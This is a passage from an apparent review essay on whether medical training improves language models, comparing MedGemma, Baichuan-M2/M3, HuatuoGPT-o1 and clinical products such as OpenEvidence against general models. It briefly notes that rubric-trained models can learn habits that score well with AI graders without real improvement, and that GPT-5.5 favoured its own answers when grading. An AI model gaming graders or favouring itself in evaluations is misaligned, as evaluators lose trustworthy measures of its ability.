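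Manik and Wang don't say whether they applied chat templates, but one result suggests that they may not have. In a larger run with the same structured prompt, Qwen wrote more than one JSON object in over 99% of its outputs, although the prompt asked for only one. With its template applied, an instruct model would normally stop after the first. The parser accepted these outputs, so Qwen's high parse coverage shows only that a program could find its answer, not that Qwen followed the instruction exactly.

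Applying the right template doesn't always raise the score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six general-purpose models on 200 mathematics questions with and without their templates, and all six did worse with them. The prompts included a solved example, which may already have shown the models what to do. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a French-English model family, also found that some instruct models did better without a template on certain tasks.

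It is unclear which layout is right for BioMistral. Its parent model was trained to follow instructions in a chat layout, but BioMistral was then trained mostly on research articles, which have no such layout. Using the chat template might restore the parent's ability to follow instructions, or the later training might have weakened the model's response to the template.

*Gaperon* deals with this by testing every model both ways and reporting the higher score, which is a fair way to measure what a model knows. For a structured task, publishing both scores with the parse coverage for each would help, because a hospital will run the model only one way and needs to know how much it could lose by choosing the wrong one.

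## Medical models that improve on their parents

Google's MedGemma is the best evidence so far that medical training can improve a recent general-purpose model. Google owns both Gemma and the method for training it, so it could add medical material while still training the model to be an assistant. Most of the medical models that performed worse than their parents date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers had further trained another company's model.

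### How Google trained MedGemma

The *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google, 2025) describes two main models, both built on Gemma 3. The smaller has 4 billion parameters and reads text and images. The larger has 27 billion and reads only text. Google adapted the larger model only through post-training, the stage that turns a raw pretrained model into an assistant, without continued pretraining on medical articles. This post-training followed Gemma 3's recipe of distillation and reinforcement learning, with medical material added.

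Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Ordinary fine-tuning shows the student one correct next token at a time, while distillation also shows it how the teacher spreads its probability over the alternatives. At each position in an answer, the team samples 256 of the teacher's tokens and minimises

$$-\sum_{v} q(v)\log p(v),$$

where $q(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $p(v)$ is the student's. If the teacher gives 70% to one antibiotic and 25% to another, the student learns that the second is a reasonable choice too.

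The teacher answered the roughly 198,500 training questions from seven medical question sets. It also wrote about 200,000 new questions, each time after seeing five existing ones as examples. The variety was limited because 92% of the existing questions came from MedMCQA.

MedGemma 27B's medical examples were mixed into its general post-training, so the model seems to share a starting point with the finished Gemma 3 assistant rather than to be built on it. Both apparently learned to follow instructions through the same recipe, and no separate medical stage followed that could have disrupted this learning. The two models are still a good matched pair because they have the same size and architecture.

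### Gains and losses at 27 billion parameters

| Test | Similar questions in the medical training? | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Yes | 74.9 | 87.7 | +12.8 |
| MedMCQA | Yes | 62.6 | 74.2 | +11.6 |
| PubMedQA | Yes | 73.4 | 76.8 | +3.4 |
| MedXpertQA (text) | No | 15.7 | 25.7 | +10.0 |
| AgentClinic, MedQA cases | Yes, as exam questions | 50.7 | 56.2 | +5.5 |
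| AgentClinic, hospital cases | No | 35.2 | 46.0 | +10.8 |
| EHRQA | No | 84.2 | 86.3 | +2.1 |
| Global MMLU Lite (general) | n/a | 75.1 | 74.5 | −0.6 |
| MMLU Pro (general) | n/a | 67.5 | 60.2 | −7.3 |

The MedQA gain is large, but the team labels MedGemma's exam scores "with test-time scaling" and puts no such label on Gemma's. Test-time scaling means using more computation on each answer, for example by reasoning for longer or combining several attempts. The later *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a MedQA score of 85.3 for a 27B MedGemma that also reads images, tested with one attempt per question. This result suggests that test-time scaling accounts for only a small part of the gap.

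MedXpertQA is better evidence, because the team used none of its questions in training. MedGemma's 25.7% is still a poor score, but it is well above Gemma's. MedGemma also gained 12 points on AfriMed-QA, a set of questions from African medical schools and exams, but that test has only 25 questions, so the gain amounts to three answers.

AgentClinic comes closer to clinical work. The model plays a doctor who questions a patient simulated by GPT-4o, orders tests, and then gives a diagnosis. The results are rather uncertain because there are only 215 cases based on MedQA and 200 based on hospital records. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for MedGemma's lead over Gemma runs from about −4 to 15 points on the MedQA cases and from about 1 to 20 on the hospital cases. The hospital gain is probably real, and Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues report it again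 in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The 4B versions of MedGemma and Gemma both had trouble following AgentClinic's instructions, so neither could do the task properly.

Google's team calls MedGemma's losses on general tests minor, which is fair for Global MMLU Lite but understates the drop on MMLU Pro. That drop of 7.3 points means about 880 more wrong answers out of 12,032. Some of it may come from differences in testing, since the team took Gemma's general scores from earlier reports. The team also suggests that MedGemma would suit work that needs instruction following, but none of the three general tests measures that directly.

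The exam gains also shrink on real patient records. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives the 27B MedGemma's accuracy on EHRNoteQA as 90.7%, against 90.3% for Gemma, a difference of four questions out of 962. Both scores were near the maximum, which left little room for a gain, but a hospital that chose MedGemma for its MedQA score would see little benefit on questions like these.

### Turning lab reports into JSON

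Another test in the same document is much closer to a structured reasoning task. Each model received a laboratory report as page images and had to return a JSON object with the name, result, unit, specimen, method and collection time of every lab test. The table gives F1 scores.

| Reports (number tested) | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 1 27B | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
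| EHR Dataset 2 (170) | 93 | 76 | 84 | 78 | 91 |
| EHR Dataset 3 (702) | 74 | 66 | 61 | 50 | 71 |
| EHR Dataset 4, synthetic (56) | 52 | 5 | 41 | 25 | 64 |
| Mendeley (14) | 89 | 69 | 83 | 85 | 85 |

The 27B MedGemma scored lower than Gemma on all four sets and failed almost completely on the synthetic reports, with a score of 5. Filling in these fields takes careful reading and a fixed answer format but little medical knowledge, so the training that had added 10 points or more on exams didn't help here. The score of 5 looks like a failure to produce the required format, although trouble reading the images could also explain it.

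For MedGemma 1.5, a 4B model released in January 2026, Google added about 8,250 lab reports to the training data, all from the first three collections in the table. The model scored 13, 21 and 39 points higher than its predecessor on those collections and overtook the 4B Gemma. It didn't improve on the Mendeley reports, which weren't in the added data, but 14 reports are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

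The comparison slightly favours MedGemma 1.5, because the team tuned the prompts by hand for that model. According to Google's *MedGemma 1.5 model card*, MedGemma's training may have made it more sensitive to the exact prompt than Gemma 3. But prompt wording is unlikely to explain gains of 21 and 39 points. Training on a few thousand examples of the actual task fixed a weakness that training on hundreds of thousands of exam questions had left in place or made worse.

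### How a model learns from a reward

MedGemma was trained partly with reinforcement learning, which several newer medical models depend on. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a checker determines which are better, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the model learns to copy answers it is given.

In an invented example, a simulated patient writes that his chest has felt tight since this morning. The model samples four different replies. A grader, usually another language model, checks each reply against a rubric, a list of criteria that carry points.

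| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to get emergency care | +6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asks if the pain spreads to the arm or jaw | +2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about earlier heart trouble | +2 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| States a firm diagnosis | −4 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The reward is the number of points earned divided by the 10 positive points available. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

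$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.32, so Reply C gets an advantage of about +1.26 and Reply B about −1.26. The developers adjust the model's parameters to make the tokens in replies with positive advantages more likely and those in the others less likely, usually with a limit on how far the model can move at each step. Then they go on to the next prompt. If all four replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so questions that are far too easy or far too hard are wasted.

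The checker can be much simpler for exam questions. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) describes a set of medical problems with verifiable answers and a verifier that checks the model's solutions. The developers first taught the model to reason at length before answering, then improved its reasoning with reinforcement learning. In the MR-Bench comparison, this training helped the weaker Llama parent far more than the stronger Qwen one.

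Unlike a check on the final answer, a rubric can also reward the steps. In principle, it could award points for exactly what a structured task requires: answering every criterion, quoting the evidence, and writing "unknown" where the record lacks the information. However, someone has to write a good rubric for every case.

### Baichuan's simulated patients

The Chinese company Baichuan automated the rubric writing, as its researchers describe in *Baichuan-M2* (2025). They built a patient simulator from anonymised cases, chosen to cover a range of specialties, common and rare diseases, ages, sexes and combinations of illnesses. The training then runs as a loop:

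1. The model talks with a simulated patient.
2. After each round, a program passes part of the conversation to a second system, which writes a rubric for that moment.
3. The model writes its next reply, and a grader scores the reply against the new rubric.
4. The developers update the model towards the higher-scoring replies, and the conversation continues.

Simulated patients sometimes repeat themselves, ramble, or start talking like the doctor. The team filtered out such conversations and trained the model only on the coherent parts, which were fragments of consultations. The team lists training on complete consultations as future work.

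Baichuan-M2 scored higher on HealthBench than the other open models its developers compared it with, and its successor did better still. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports a HealthBench score of 65.1 for the new model, against 63.3 for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. On the benchmark's hardest questions, M3 scored 44.4 and GPT-5.2 scored 42.0. The developers credit the gains over M2 to consultation training, saying that M3 more often asks about missing history and risk factors.

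Training on consultations might help models notice missing information, which the medical versions of Llama 3 did badly in the LongHealth tests. A model that has learned to ask a patient about smoking may also be more likely to write "unknown" when a record doesn't mention it. But these are different behaviours, and HealthBench rewards only asking the patient.

### Practice for the test?

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025). A language model, GPT-4.1 in the official version, decides whether each reply meets the criteria. The test has almost the same form as the training Baichuan gave its model, in which an automated grader scored health conversations against lists of criteria.

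Training a model this way is legitimate. According to that 2025 paper, the rubric-trained model's training data was kept separate from HealthBench. A company that wants a good consultation model should also train it on consultations. But this training limits what we can infer from a high score about other tasks. A model can learn general habits that earn points from AI graders, such as mentioning warning signs and suggesting follow-up, without getting better at applying one fixed rule to one record.

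The *Medmarks* results also suggest that Baichuan-M3's training did not improve its medical reasoning in general. The model beat its parent on open-ended medical questions but not on those with checkable answers, and a general improvement would probably have produced at least some gain on both. Baichuan-M2 did gain on the questions with checkable answers, perhaps because it had learned to reason at length.

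*Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison. It also used simulated patients, but it trained its model, DoctorAgent-RL, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested both models on HealthBench under identical conditions. DoctorAgent-RL scored 22.3%, well above its parent. Reinforcement learning on consultations can therefore improve a small instruct model on health conversations from another source, although a model that scores 22.3% is still far from useful to a patient.

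In HealthBench, unlike in a structured task, the model can answer in any format and doesn't see the grading criteria. Developers could apply reward training to filling in forms as easily as to conversations, and Wang and colleagues did something close to this with clinical trial design.

### Training for a single task

Developers use "fine-tuning" for both general medical training and training for a single medical task, so the two are easy to confuse. Training for a single task uses labelled examples of that task and usually has a much larger effect than general medical training.

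EHRQA's questions concern the histories of synthetic patients, and many require the model to combine several entries in a record. MedGemma's general medical training raised its accuracy 2.1 points above Gemma's. When Google's team then used reinforcement learning on 10,437 EHRQA questions, MedGemma's accuracy rose from 86.3% to 93.6%, which cut its errors by about half. The test questions came from only 19 patients, and the team didn't give Gemma the same extra training, so the experiment can't show whether MedGemma was the better starting point. Jeong and colleagues trained both the medical model and its parent in each pair, and the two nearly always tied on clinical notes.

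The broadest comparison is *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested large language models on 12 biomedical text datasets. The datasets cover six kinds of task, such as finding disease names, classifying articles and answering questions. For each dataset, the paper compared the large models with the best published results from smaller models that other researchers had fine-tuned for that task. The smaller models, mostly descendants of BERT, including BioBERT, did better on 10 of the 12 datasets than large models given only a prompt and up to five examples.

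The smaller models averaged 0.654, and the best average for prompted large models was 0.486. (Chen and colleagues give the second figure as 0.51 in their introduction, but their results show that 0.51 is the average for fine-tuned large models.) The gap was widest in extraction. On the NCBI disease set, the specialised model reached an F1 of 0.909 and GPT-4 0.599. On MedQA, GPT-4 did better, answering 71.6% of questions correctly compared with 42.0% for the specialised model.

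The specialised models had both biomedical pretraining and fine-tuning on the task, so their wins don't show that biomedical pretraining was responsible. In another of Chen's comparisons, fine-tuning Llama 2 13B on each task raised its average from 0.284 to 0.513. PMC-Llama 13B, which was also pretrained on 4.8 million biomedical papers, did worse than Llama 2 on 10 of the 12 sets after the same fine-tuning. The two models aren't a matched pair, because PMC-Llama is based on the original Llama, but fine-tuning on the task clearly contributed more than biomedical pretraining.

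Newer general-purpose models have narrowed the extraction gap but not closed it. Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026) repeated much of Chen's protocol with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*. GPT-5 answered 95.6% of MedQA correctly. On the NCBI disease set, its F1 was 0.691, up from GPT-4's 0.599 but far below the specialised model's 0.909 and BioBERT's 2019 score of 0.897. It did better at finding chemical names, scoring 0.874 against a specialised model's 0.950.

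Part of the remaining gap comes from annotation conventions. These tests usually count a name as correct only if it starts and ends exactly where the annotators marked it. If they marked "breast cancer" and the model returns "hereditary breast cancer", the model has identified the disease but is penalized twice, for a wrong name and a missed one. A small model can learn where these annotators start and end names from thousands of labelled sentences, but five examples are too few to teach this. The causality studies had the same problem, since the experts had habits that a model couldn't infer from the report.

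Some of the gap, though, comes from poor instruction following. In simplifying articles for lay readers, GPT-4 adapted to the style of the examples and scored 0.486, while GPT-5 kept writing long explanations and scored 0.221. Hou and colleagues also took the specialised models' scores from Chen's paper instead of running those models again. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the gap may have shrunk further since.

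Most structured reasoning tasks have too few labelled examples. The training portions of these extraction sets have thousands of items, whereas Heckmann's first causality study had 150 reports and Zhang's had 46 protocols. A team with so few would do better to put them in the prompt or keep them for testing than to train on them.

### A model for diabetes

Hwang, Namayanja and Park (2026), in *Reflection- and Curriculum-Based Instruction Tuning for Diabetes-Specialized Large Language Models*, report a much larger gain than any of these, 59% overall on Llama 3.1 8B. They had GPT-4 rewrite weak training examples, then trained the model on easier examples first. Accuracy rose from 34% to 44% on diabetes questions from MedQA and from 30% to 53% on those from MedMCQA.

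The comparison with the parent isn't sound enough to support the 59%. Hwang and colleagues don't say whether they used the raw or the instruct version of Llama. The parent scored 21% on the diabetes part of MedNLI, where guessing among three labels would get about 33%. Even the finished model got only 39% on MedNLI. Dorfner and colleagues measured 74.1% for the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MedNLI as a whole. The parent in Hwang's study was probably failing to give usable answers, in which case almost any instruction tuning would have produced a large gain. The study's breakdown fits this explanation, because about 60% of the average rise on the five question and extraction tests came from the first, ordinary round of tuning.

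The team also compared its model with GPT-4o-mini, which scored far higher on answering questions but far lower on extracting adverse drug events (5% against 39%). The extraction result may not show a benefit from specialisation. GPT-4o-mini's five scores (75%, 75%, 100%, 75% and 5%) are all multiples of five, so the team may have tested it on as few as 20 items per task. GPT-4o-mini may also have scored 5% on extraction because it used a different format from the one the scoring expected.

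The differences in the diet results are too small to matter much. Over ten meal plans from each model, the specialised model's diet quality score was 0.66% higher than GPT-4's, and the simulated rise in blood sugar from its plans was about 1.5% smaller.

### What the successful models share

The best-supported explanation is that medical models improve most on tests that resemble their training. MedGemma gained most on exams, gained almost nothing on questions about discharge summaries, and did much worse than its parent on lab reports until Google trained it on them. Baichuan-M3 improved on open-ended questions, the kind its training rewards had prepared it for. MedGemma's gains on MedXpertQA and AgentClinic's hospital cases are among the exceptions, but those tests also require medical knowledge and a diagnosis, which exam questions teach.

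Good instruction training also seems to matter. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma team, 2025) credits post-training with large improvements in instruction following, and MedGemma went through the same process with medical data added. DoctorAgent-RL started from an instruct model. But starting from an instruct model isn't enough, because Med42-v2-70B and Meditron3 also had recent instruct parents and did worse than them on clinical tasks.

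Medical reward training looks promising, but the evidence is incomplete. HuatuoGPT-o1, Baichuan-M2 and DoctorAgent-RL all improved on their parents in at least one comparison, but reinforcement learning on mathematics or general problems might have produced some of the same gains. Testing this would require training two copies of the same parent, one with medical rewards and one with an equal amount of non-medical reward training. There is even less evidence that varied data helps. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a mixture of four kinds of medical text worked better than any one kind, but the mixture was also four times as large.

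None of these successes comes from a test that required the model to apply fixed criteria to a record and justify each answer. The lack of such a test matters more for MedGemma 2, which *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced on 3 December. The model is built on Gemma 4 and can query patient records and compute clinical scores, according to *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026). The smaller version scores 82.3% on MedQA, up from 69.1% for MedGemma 1.5 (Redacción Médica, *MedGemma 2*, 2026). The gain reflects both the new medical training and the move from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, and an exam score is a poor guide to whether the model can fill in a clinical score from a patient's record.

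## Large general-purpose models against medical models and clinical products

A hospital can choose any system it can afford and is allowed to use. Medical models therefore compete with general-purpose models many times their size and with commercial products built for doctors, as well as with the base models they were adapted from.

### Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

Google's Med-PaLM 2 was the strongest early evidence for medical models. In 2023 Google reported that it scored 86.5% on MedQA, about 19 points above the first Med-PaLM. Its developers had switched to a newer base model, fine-tuned it on medical questions, and used a prompting method that combined several attempts at each answer, so the gain does not measure the effect of medical tuning alone.

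Microsoft researchers responded later that year with Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4 that reached 90.2% on the same test without any medical fine-tuning. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*. For each new question, a program picks similar solved questions as examples, which include step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote itself. The model then answers the question several times with the options in a different order, and the most common answer is used, so a tendency to pick "A" can't decide the result. *OpenMedLM* made the same case for prompting open models.

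With Medprompt, GPT-4 got the top score on MedQA without medical tuning. No one compared it with a medically tuned GPT-4, so the result doesn't show how tuning would have affected its performance.

The method also suits exams better than forms, since it needs similar solved questions and a list of options to shuffle. Yuan and colleagues tried versions of both ideas on a structured task, in which a model reads a description of a seizure and returns likelihoods for seven brain regions in a fixed format. Together they raised the scores of six of seven open models, but the gain was statistically significant for only one by McNemar's test. Some of the retrieved examples may also have been near copies of the test cases. A simple program that looked up the most similarly worded case scored 55.7, but its score fell to 49.0 when the team kept cases from the same publication together.

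### Ninety-five models on clinical text

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 95 models on clinical text instead of exams. It includes 87 tasks in nine languages, such as finding symptoms in a note, assigning diagnosis codes and writing summaries. Of these tasks, 68 use hospital notes or case reports and 19 use online consultations. Each model was tested on every task in three ways: with no examples, with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and with five solved examples. A model's overall score is its average across the tasks, out of 100. The tasks use different measures, so the average is more useful for ranking models than for judging how good any of them is.

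Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest without examples, at 44.8, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o at 44.2 each. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 92 on US licensing questions. Models scored lowest on coding and matching terms to standard vocabularies, where the best score was 9.9.

Few of the medical models did well. MedGemma 27B scored 40.8 and Gemma 39.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). HuatuoGPT-o1-72B scored 41.0, slightly less than its parent, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, at 41.6, although the paper's discussion credits its reinforcement learning with notable gains. UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 20.2, while the general version scored 29.0. Wu and colleagues also compare Me-LLaMA (32.3) with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (39.1), but Me-LLaMA was built from the older Llama 2.

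Wu and colleagues attribute the medical models' weaker results to old base models, training text drawn from research articles instead of patient records, and too little variety in the training instructions. They add that several medical models gave fewer valid responses. An old base model explains why Me-LLaMA scores below a newer Llama, but not why a medical model scores below the model it was built on. Narrow training could explain that, and the gains from adding solved examples to the prompt are consistent with this explanation. With five examples, OpenBioLLM-8B rose from 14.2 to 33.1 and Meditron-70B from 15.7 to 32.1. But Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, also nearly doubled its score, so examples may help weak models most.

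MedGemma is again the exception. With five examples it scored 52.0, fifth among the 95 models and about level with DeepSeek-R1 (51.4), which has 25 times as many parameters.

### Fifty-six models in twelve languages

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested 56 models on six sets of exam and statement-checking questions, translated into 12 languages, including English and Wolof. They wrote the prompts in the language of the question and ran every test five times. Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini led with 77.3% and 77.2%, and GPT-5 scored 76.0% with its reasoning set to the minimum.

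MedGemma beat Gemma on all six sets and in all 12 languages. Three of the four HuatuoGPT-o1 models scored higher than their general counterparts, mostly by less than four points, and the fourth scored lower. Both OpenBioLLM models, MedReason-8B and Bio-Medical-LLaMA-3-8B (the larger of the two biomedical models in Zhang's study of protocols) also scored lower, in some cases by more than 20 points.

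Zhang's study did not compare Bio-Medical-LLaMA-3-8B with its parent, Llama 3 8B. Yang and colleagues came closest, but they compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained to handle more languages. That is an advantage on a test in 12 languages. The OpenBioLLM results have the same problem.

### Size, age and reasoning

The two studies include enough related models to compare medical training with other ways of raising a score. The rows from Yang and colleagues give accuracy, and the rows from Wu and colleagues give the overall score. The prompts contained no examples unless noted.

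| Change | Study | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, from 4B to 27B | Yang and colleagues | 37.7 | 58.8 | +21.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, medical training | Yang and colleagues | 58.8 | 64.8 | +6.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, medical training | Yang and colleagues | 37.7 | 42.0 | +4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1, reasoning training | Yang and colleagues | 69.2 | 74.6 | +5.4 |
| Llama 3.1, from 8B to 70B | Wu and colleagues | 29.0 | 39.1 | +10.1 |
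| Gemma 3 27B, medical training | Wu and colleagues | 39.9 | 40.8 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, five solved examples | Wu and colleagues | 44.2 | 51.4 | +7.2 |

Even in the best medical pair, model size affected performance far more than medical training did. On exam-style questions, Google's medical training helped about as much as general training in reasoning. On clinical text, it helped much less than adding five examples to the prompt.

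The size gap in Zhang's study could therefore easily hide any effect of medical training. But newer or larger models aren't always better. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored 35.1 on Wu's tasks, while the older and smaller Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 39.9.

### Advice on treating HIV

Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, tested models on the kind of question a junior doctor might ask a specialist. They wrote or adapted 63 open-ended questions: 11 on basic facts, 10 short patient questions, 21 long cases, and the same 21 cases with a misleading remark added. In one case, the remark was that the doctor had recently diagnosed lung cancer in a patient with similar symptoms. Seven general-purpose models and three medical models answered each question five times. GPT-4o scored each answer from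 0 to 5 by comparing it with an approved answer.

| Model | Medical? | Comprehension | Reasoning | Knowledge | Avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 4.12 | 4.03 | 4.49 | 4.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 4.08 | 3.98 | 4.43 | 4.85 |
| MedGemma-27B | Yes | 3.96 | 3.87 | 4.38 | 4.84 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | No | 3.89 | 3.68 | 4.21 | 4.82 |
| Gemma 3-27B | No | 3.63 | 3.51 | 3.94 | 4.59 |
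| Meditron 3-70B | Yes | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.90 | 4.68 |
| Med42 v2-70B | Yes | 3.61 | 3.45 | 3.90 | 4.55 |

The table leaves out three weaker general-purpose models. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues write that MedGemma often ranked second. It came third on these averages, but it beat Claude on comprehension and reasoning in the long cases. Med42 lost points partly because it gave no answer to several questions.

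Gemma and MedGemma are the only matched pair, and medical training helped there on all four measures. Meditron 3 and Med42 did worse than Llama 3.3, but neither was built from it. The team warns that the models differ in generation, scale and overall ability, so the ranking can't show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective. They are less careful in their recommendations, where they conclude from the results that current medical fine-tuning strategies "are insufficient".

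GPT-4o's safety scores are probably too high. Four clinicians rated nine of the answers, and their scores were on average 1.22 points lower. GPT-4o ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the clinicians, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

### OpenEvidence and UpToDate against frontier models

Many doctors now use products such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI, which answer clinical questions from medical sources, rather than using a downloadable medical model or a frontier model (one of the most capable available) directly. Two studies published in June 2026 compared such products with frontier models and reached opposite conclusions.

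In the first, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared both products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that they used questions from MedQA and HealthBench, with three AI models grading the answers, and 100 real questions from physicians. Three doctors from a group of twelve graded each answer to the physicians' questions without knowing which system had written it.

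EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that the frontier models scored highest on all three parts of the evaluation. On the exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On open-ended conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, while the two clinical products scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

Both makers objected to the study. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, pointing out that frontier models had probably trained on the public questions and their answers. It also alleged a conflict of interest, saying it had refused the researchers access to its system, which they wanted in order to build a competing product. UpToDate said that the sample was small and that outsiders couldn't reproduce it. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had made the required disclosures. Contamination is a serious objection to the exam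 scores but a much weaker one to the results on the 100 physician questions. However, the team published only samples of those questions, so nobody else can check them.

In the second study, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. They compared it with newer models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers and said which was better, or that they were about equal. If a system wins $W$ of its $N$ comparisons and loses $L$, its win difference is

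$$\frac{W - L}{N}.$$

| Win difference | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7% | −2.1% | −1.5% | −21.1% |
| Clinical utility | +29.6% | +3.5% | −13.7% | −19.4% |

OpenEvidence also won on completeness, verifiability and the quality of its sources. Its lead was smaller but still clear among doctors without an OpenEvidence account and on HealthBench questions.

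The authors have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the evaluation. They typically spent about two minutes on a comparison, which is enough time to form a preference but hardly enough to check the facts in both answers. In the main analysis they saw no citations, yet OpenEvidence's largest lead (38.8%) was for the quality of its sources, which they could judge only from what the text mentioned. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system led on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. Length may therefore partly explain why GPT-5.5 came last, but it doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own.

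The studies may disagree partly because their questions came from different sources. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while theirs came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of system that doctors had originally chosen for the questions performed better. Adam Rodman, a physician who uses both kinds, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and uses a general model for tricky cases. If other doctors do the same, each result could be correct for the type of question that study used.

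Feng's team also had the frontier models grade the same pairs. The models mostly agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. This is a reason to trust the AI-graded parts of the NYU study less than the part that doctors graded.

Smaller tests are also split. In *Battle of the Bots*, OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot ranked highest among 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support* found ChatGPT-4o 2.5 times as likely as OpenEvidence to give a fully accurate answer about heart valve treatments, though the confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 6.14. *GastroGPT* reports that a model customised for gastroenterology received an average expert rating of 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, compared with 5.6 to 7.8 for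 general models.

### Why a product isn't a biomedical model

When a doctor asks a question, a product like OpenEvidence searches medical sources, adds the relevant passages to the prompt, and has a model write an answer with references. Its developers also choose the hidden instructions and the layout. According to *OpenEvidence*, a review of the product, the company calls its system a "specialized clinical model" trained on peer-reviewed work. Feng's comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the search, so a win for OpenEvidence is weak evidence for biomedical training.

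A clinical product can score higher than the model it runs on. On HealthBench Professional, a set of difficult clinical conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians workspace, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI made both the test and the product, so the size of the gain may differ on other work.

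Giving a model retrieved text doesn't always improve its answers. When Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma excerpts from HIV guidelines, both models' answers got slightly worse. Sometimes the models declined to answer when the excerpts didn't contain the answer, or discussed the excerpts instead of the question. After the team excluded questions where the models had responded that the guidelines weren't useful, the excerpts improved Llama's answers to the harder questions but still made its answers to the easy ones worse.

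Neither June study tested structured reasoning. Feng's team excluded documentation and summarising, and the doctors judged ordinary written answers. The studies didn't test whether OpenEvidence can complete a Naranjo form from a case report, though it may be very good at finding the evidence for a drug reaction.

### Frontier and life-science models in 2026

On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, close to what GPT-5.4 scored without the clinicians' workspace. Answers written by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The grading may favour the models a little, since a busy doctor is less likely to write down every point the criteria reward.

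*LiveClin* (2026) tests models on recent clinical cases to avoid answers that have leaked into training data. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored highest among the models. On a sample of 100 cases, they did slightly better than attending physicians but worse than chief physicians. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, was well behind the chief physicians. Stronger general models have since been released, so these scores probably understate the performance of what a hospital can now buy.

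Specialised training can still add something at this level. OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and has compared it with its own general models. The first version beat GPT-5.4 on six of 11 laboratory research tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind*. For the updated version, OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* gives these results:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Change in tokens used |
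|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 25.1% | 27.5% | −7.2% |
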